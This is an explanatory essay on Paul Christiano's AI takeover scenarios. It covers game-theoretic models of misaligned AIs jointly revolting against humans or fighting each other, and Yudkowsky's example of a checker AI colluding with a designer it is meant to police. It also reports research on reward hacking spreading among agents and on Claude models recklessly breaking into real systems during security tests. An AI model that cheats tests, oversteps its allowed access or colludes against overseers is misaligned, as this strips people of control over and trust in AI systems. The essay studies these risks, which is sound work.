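About a year after the essay appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo went back to it for examples of influence-seeking systems, found that "it's all very vague", and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He wrote under *What failure looks like* that the passage about the cascade did not make clear what the automated systems would be doing, or how to tell a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. He asked whether AI would need to control the armed forces or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

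Rohin Shah also found the essay short on concrete detail, but he thought its second half was a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent. Christiano defends the lack of detail in the essay itself, saying that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. That excuses him from naming the date and the first system to fail, but it doesn't answer Ngo. The argument depends on a point past which people could not recover, and nobody can tell how close that point is without some idea of what people need to keep in order to recover.

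The later accounts partly fill the gap. In his talk, Christiano describes a world where AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, would fight any war and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He thinks they would probably succeed if they all wanted to disempower humanity. He thought people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system had turned on them at the time of the talk. This roughly addresses the question of infrastructure and armies, but not how much the systems would need to cooperate.

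### What the laboratories have found

Christiano made a prediction in the talk that people could check. If the problem is real, he said, there is a very good chance of fairly compelling laboratory demonstrations, though connecting them with the outside world would take some imagination. He put his confidence in the outcomes he described at "tens of percent". In 2021 he had told Filan that he was not persuaded by arguments that misaligned AI would hide itself perfectly. Some systems, he said, might want to fail in more mundane ways, such as grabbing an island in the Caribbean instead of waiting for a chance at the stars.

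In 2023 Christiano told Patel that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could with some help produce weak examples of a system bypassing people to get its reward. He thought it plausible that GPT-5 would produce compelling ones. For systems that want something other than reward, he said only that he would not put the chance below one in a thousand for GPT-5.

The prediction about reward hacking has held up well. Models cheat in experiments and in ordinary programming work, sometimes after reasoning that they should not. Researchers have also found emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

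In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other groups studied a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers openly ask for the bad behaviour in the prompt so that the model does not learn to behave that way by default. Tan and colleagues found that this can prevent emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues found that it can reduce reward hacking during reinforcement learning. However, developers may struggle to predict which prompts will work, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect. The technique is relevant to Christiano's worry about what a system will learn, because it suggests that developers can influence this without punishing any behaviour.

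In 2026 Anthropic examined four unplanned and more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It had at first attributed the break-ins to honest confusion, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. To test this, researchers restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence about whether the systems were real. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

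In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models did this only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. These results also come from the company that built the models, though METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

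These incidents show AI systems doing harm that their makers did not want while pursuing a task, but they do not show influence-seeking in Christiano's sense. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide what the models had done and no coordination between agents. The lower rate in newer models is good news, but those models may have learned to avoid harm in general or only harm that is likely to be noticed, and either would lower the rate. The lack of concealment favours the first explanation for now.

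Christiano expected clear experimental evidence to come before the serious failures, but Anthropic built the laboratory version of this behaviour only after the break-ins. Although the company had seen milder forms, its tests before release did not show that the behaviour could be this severe.

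## Would misaligned AIs fight each other or act together against humans?

Christiano's second story depends on many AI systems failing together. In a world full of AI, one system that turns against people poses little threat, because the others can oppose it or alert people in time. In his February 2023 talk on takeover, Christiano explained how this protection could last for years and then disappear all at once.

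### Two equilibria

Suppose the most capable AI systems are all misaligned and could overpower people together but not separately. A revolt then makes sense for each system only if the others revolt too. Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup and described two equilibria. In one, people are basically in control and every system behaves, because the others would crush any that didn't. In the other, people have lost control, and no system fears the others because each expects them to join the revolt. The systems can have exactly the same goals in both equilibria, with only their expectations of each other changing.

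An invented example shows how this works. The payoffs are illustrative and do not come from Christiano.

| | The revolt succeeds | The revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system joins | 3 | −1 |
| The system stays loyal | 1 | 1 |

If a system assigns probability p to the revolt succeeding, joining is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average. This is more than the 1 it gets for staying loyal when p is above one half. If a war leaves people too busy to punish failed rebels, failure is worth 0 instead of −1. Joining is then worth 3p, and the system joins if p is above one third.

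Suppose, for simplicity, that a revolt's chance of success equals the share of systems that join. A system then does better by staying loyal if no others join and by revolting if all the others do, so universal loyalty and universal revolt are both equilibria. If 40% of systems go wrong, the rest stay loyal in peacetime but join them during a war.

The example assumes that a system gains nothing from a revolt it didn't join. If loyal systems shared the gains, each would prefer to let others take the risk, and the revolt might never start. This incentive to stay out is less of an obstacle in Christiano's account, where a system that joins can seize control of its own reward.

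### What could start a revolt

Christiano again named war as the most obvious trigger, because it makes odd behaviour harder to notice and gives cover to any system that acts against humans. In his talk, the cascade spreads through the systems' expectations about whether a takeover will succeed. A few systems predict that it probably will and start behaving strangely. The world then looks less under control, so more systems infer that people are losing and disrupt their own small part of it. Systems might also tell each other directly that now is the time, as human rebels do.

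The more easily AI could win, the fewer other systems a system must expect to join a revolt before it joins too. Suppose that in the example the odds of success rise steadily with the share of systems that join, and success is certain once half do. A system then joins if it expects at least a quarter of the others to join, or a sixth during a war. Christiano therefore thinks that human control becomes less stable as AI grows more powerful, even if the systems' goals get no worse.

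In his 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano raised a related possibility that requires no strategic thinking about the odds. Anyone with a copy of an AI system can replay it a billion times and search for a message that makes it misbehave. Rival countries would presumably do this to each other's systems. If it is easier to get an AI to grab power than to fight for the other side, this tampering would favour AI systems that seek control, even though neither country intended that.

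### Would the most powerful systems keep order?

Richard Ngo doubted that influential AI systems would want a catastrophe, since they would have the most to lose. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, he argued that they would have reason to police one another and to strengthen safeguards against disasters. He pointed out that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. The leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to hold each other to their promises afterwards. In the numerical example, his objection raises the value of loyalty. If loyalty is worth 2, a system joins only when it thinks success is more than 75% likely.

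Wei Dai replied that loyalty might be worth less to an AI system than it looks, because the system may expect people to take back its influence eventually. It may also expect to seize a lot of human property in the chaos, or expect frightened people to hand it more power to deal with the crisis. On coordination, he cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders became independent rulers without especially strong agreements among themselves. He thought today's leaders refrain from coups mostly because they don't see what they would gain, particularly in rich democracies.

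The warlords are a good example of how a collapse can happen without a conspiracy. But they also spent years fighting each other, so rebels who revolt at the same time won't necessarily stay united.

Ngo then narrowed the question to whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe and profit from it while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually reach that point if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo said they probably would, but it depended on messy details such as whether attack gets easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, and how willing the rest are to gamble.

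Dai saw one main alternative, in which influence-seeking systems expect to end up with most of the universe anyway and so have no reason to revolt. He considered this almost as bad for humanity's long-run prospects. If he is right, people could lose control even if AI systems successfully police each other.

The result might also vary by country. Carl Shulman illustrated his patchwork world with a case in which AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI assistants and army stay under human control. AI-controlled and human-controlled states then both survive. This outcome requires a close balance of power and failures that stay local. It seems hard to reconcile with a worldwide cascade, unless AI systems differ so much between countries that a revolt in one is little evidence about the chances in another.

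### Could they strike a bargain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems would act as one. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and exclude humans, because they could reason about each other's code to tell which promises would be kept, which humans couldn't do.

In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, and a checker that can verify this commitment approves them. In a simpler version without such commitments, the designer hides in its plans the code for a new AI that will visibly split the universe between the two.

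In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) answered that the first systems able to cooperate this way will probably be too messy to read, so they will have to study their own and each other's behaviour with the same kinds of tools people use. He thought Yudkowsky had identified something important in the long run but had asserted without argument that it mattered early on.

Christiano also thought developers needn't rely on a checker's incentives, because they can keep searching until training produces an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. For Yudkowsky to be right, AI systems would have to be inclined to cooperate, and training would also have to fail to produce a checker that raises such objections anyway. Christiano acknowledged that he might be misreading Yudkowsky.

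Christiano seems right about early systems, but his two equilibria don't depend on AIs reading each other's code. Rebelling AIs only need to agree on when to start, and can negotiate how to divide the universe later. An AI checker that objects reliably during training may also be deceptively aligned, and stop objecting when a takeover becomes possible.

### The case for a fight

The blogger titotal thinks AI systems couldn't put off that dispute until later. If each one wants to turn the whole universe into whatever it values most, every other AI is as much a threat to it as people are. Even a new version of the same software is an enemy if an update has changed its goal from making blue paperclips to making red ones. Each AI therefore has limited time to act, because more rivals appear while it gathers strength.

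In titotal's simple model, an AI's chance of final victory is its chance of beating humanity divided by the number of equally strong contenders. Suppose the chance of beating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year. If the number of contenders grows more slowly than that, the AI should wait until it is almost sure to win. If the number triples every year, waiting one year lowers its chance of final victory from 1% to about 0.7% (2% divided by three), so it should attack at once, and will almost certainly fail. People would then see many failed attacks, and titotal expects plenty of such warnings if takeover is slow. The other AI systems might even help people defeat whichever one was closest to winning.

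In titotal's model, two AIs each choose whether to attack the other or wait so that both can grow. Each scores 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 51 and the other scores 10. Attacking is better whatever the other does, so they fight and both end up worse off than if they had waited. But this result depends on the one-point advantage of a surprise attack over waiting. If a surprise attack scored 49 instead of 51, an AI that expected the other to wait would wait too, while one that expected an attack would still attack. There would again be two equilibria, as in Christiano's talk, and the peaceful one would be an alliance against people.

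The argument that misaligned AIs would fight each other also depends on their having goals that leave no room for compromise. titotal took this premise from common arguments about AI risk without necessarily agreeing with it. Two AIs that each want a secure high score have less to fight about than two that each want all the matter in the universe.

People might try to exploit any rivalry between AI systems, a hope that *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes and rejects. The argument for it is that AI systems owe each other no loyalty and people choose which ones to run and in what conditions, so people can make AIs betray each other more often than they betray people. That advantage lasts only while people set the conditions, and they may no longer do so in the world Christiano describes, where AI systems run the data centres.

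### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments relevant to the idea of a cascade. More than 20,000 AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

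Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. On the next problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated.

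This resembles Christiano's cascade, but the agents were not betting on what the others would do. A cheat passes the faulty test whether or not anyone else cheats, whereas a failed revolt gets the rebel shut down. Vaid suggests that agents took acceptance of a cheat as permission, or learned from a teammate how to pass. None of them was trying to gain control of anything. The effect of the warnings gives some support to Ngo's idea of mutual policing, although in one team experiment 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

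The results also bear on how similar AI systems are, which matters because Christiano's argument requires all the most capable ones to share the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, while cheating spread through networks of copies of a single OpenAI model. Cheating might therefore spread less easily through a mixture of models, but Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Differences in how models treat a faulty test also don't show whether they would differ about joining a revolt.

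### Would people die?

In 2023 Christiano told Patel he had guessed there was about a 50:50 chance that AI systems would kill people after a takeover. He thought the systems would have a weak incentive to do so, because they could take people's weapons and nearly all their property while killing only a small fraction of the population.

A common argument is that an AI would kill people to use their atoms for something else. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had argued that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them, and Christiano replied with rough estimates. He guessed that killing everyone would increase AI systems' resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The larger disadvantage to the AIs of sparing people is having to keep the Earth habitable while industry expands at enormous speed, which he guessed would slow them down by about a month.

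Keeping humans alive would take so little of the AIs' resources that even a slight preference about human survival would decide whether they did it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens. He expected the motives of a civilisation of AIs to be messy and complicated, and they could easily include a mild wish not to murder whoever is already there. They could also include a mild dislike of people, but he thought spite was much less likely to develop through AI training than through human evolution.

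He also argued that an AI that seems able to kill everyone can't be sure its situation is real. Perhaps people succeeded in building aligned AI and are now running a simulation to find out how other AIs would behave. They might give a billionth of the universe to the kinds that spare people. Killing people gains the AI almost nothing, so it should prefer a chance at that reward. Critics answer that whoever hands out such rewards could use those resources for countless other things, and it is unclear why they would choose human survival. Soares added that an AI that cares slightly about something like humans might replace them with a version it likes better.

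Christiano thought the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover was conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days to spare people makes almost no difference to AI civilisation as a whole, but it can make one side lose a war, so each side may strip people of resources or ruin the climate to get ahead.

A war between AI systems and people is deadliest if the AI is fairly weak. It might use biological weapons, carry out threats to make people back down, or find that killing people is the only reliable way to stop them from resisting. People could also use AI to kill each other in wars or terrorist attacks without any AI takeover. Christiano had earlier told Robin Hanson that he had no strong view on how likely outright war was and that it mattered little to the 2019 scenario, but it matters much more to the question of who survives.

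Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. AIs that bargained as smoothly as Yudkowsky expects would also avoid most such fights. If AIs fight each other, as titotal expects, people are more likely to prevent a takeover but probably less likely to survive one.

In 2023 Christiano gave probabilities for these outcomes. He defined "most humans" as more than half, and "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

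| Outcome | Estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

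The 11% is half of the 22%, which matches what he told Patel. The top two estimates therefore overlap and can't be added together. Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. He assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. Without any such efforts, he would have raised the 15% to about 50%.

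One commenter worried that a 50% chance of death after a takeover would not alarm readers enough, because they might imagine the other 50% as a small utopia. Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying seemed to him about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He hadn't thought much about the exact figure, because he found any of these chances of billions of deaths unacceptable and also cared a great deal about whether humanity would go on to build a flourishing civilisation.
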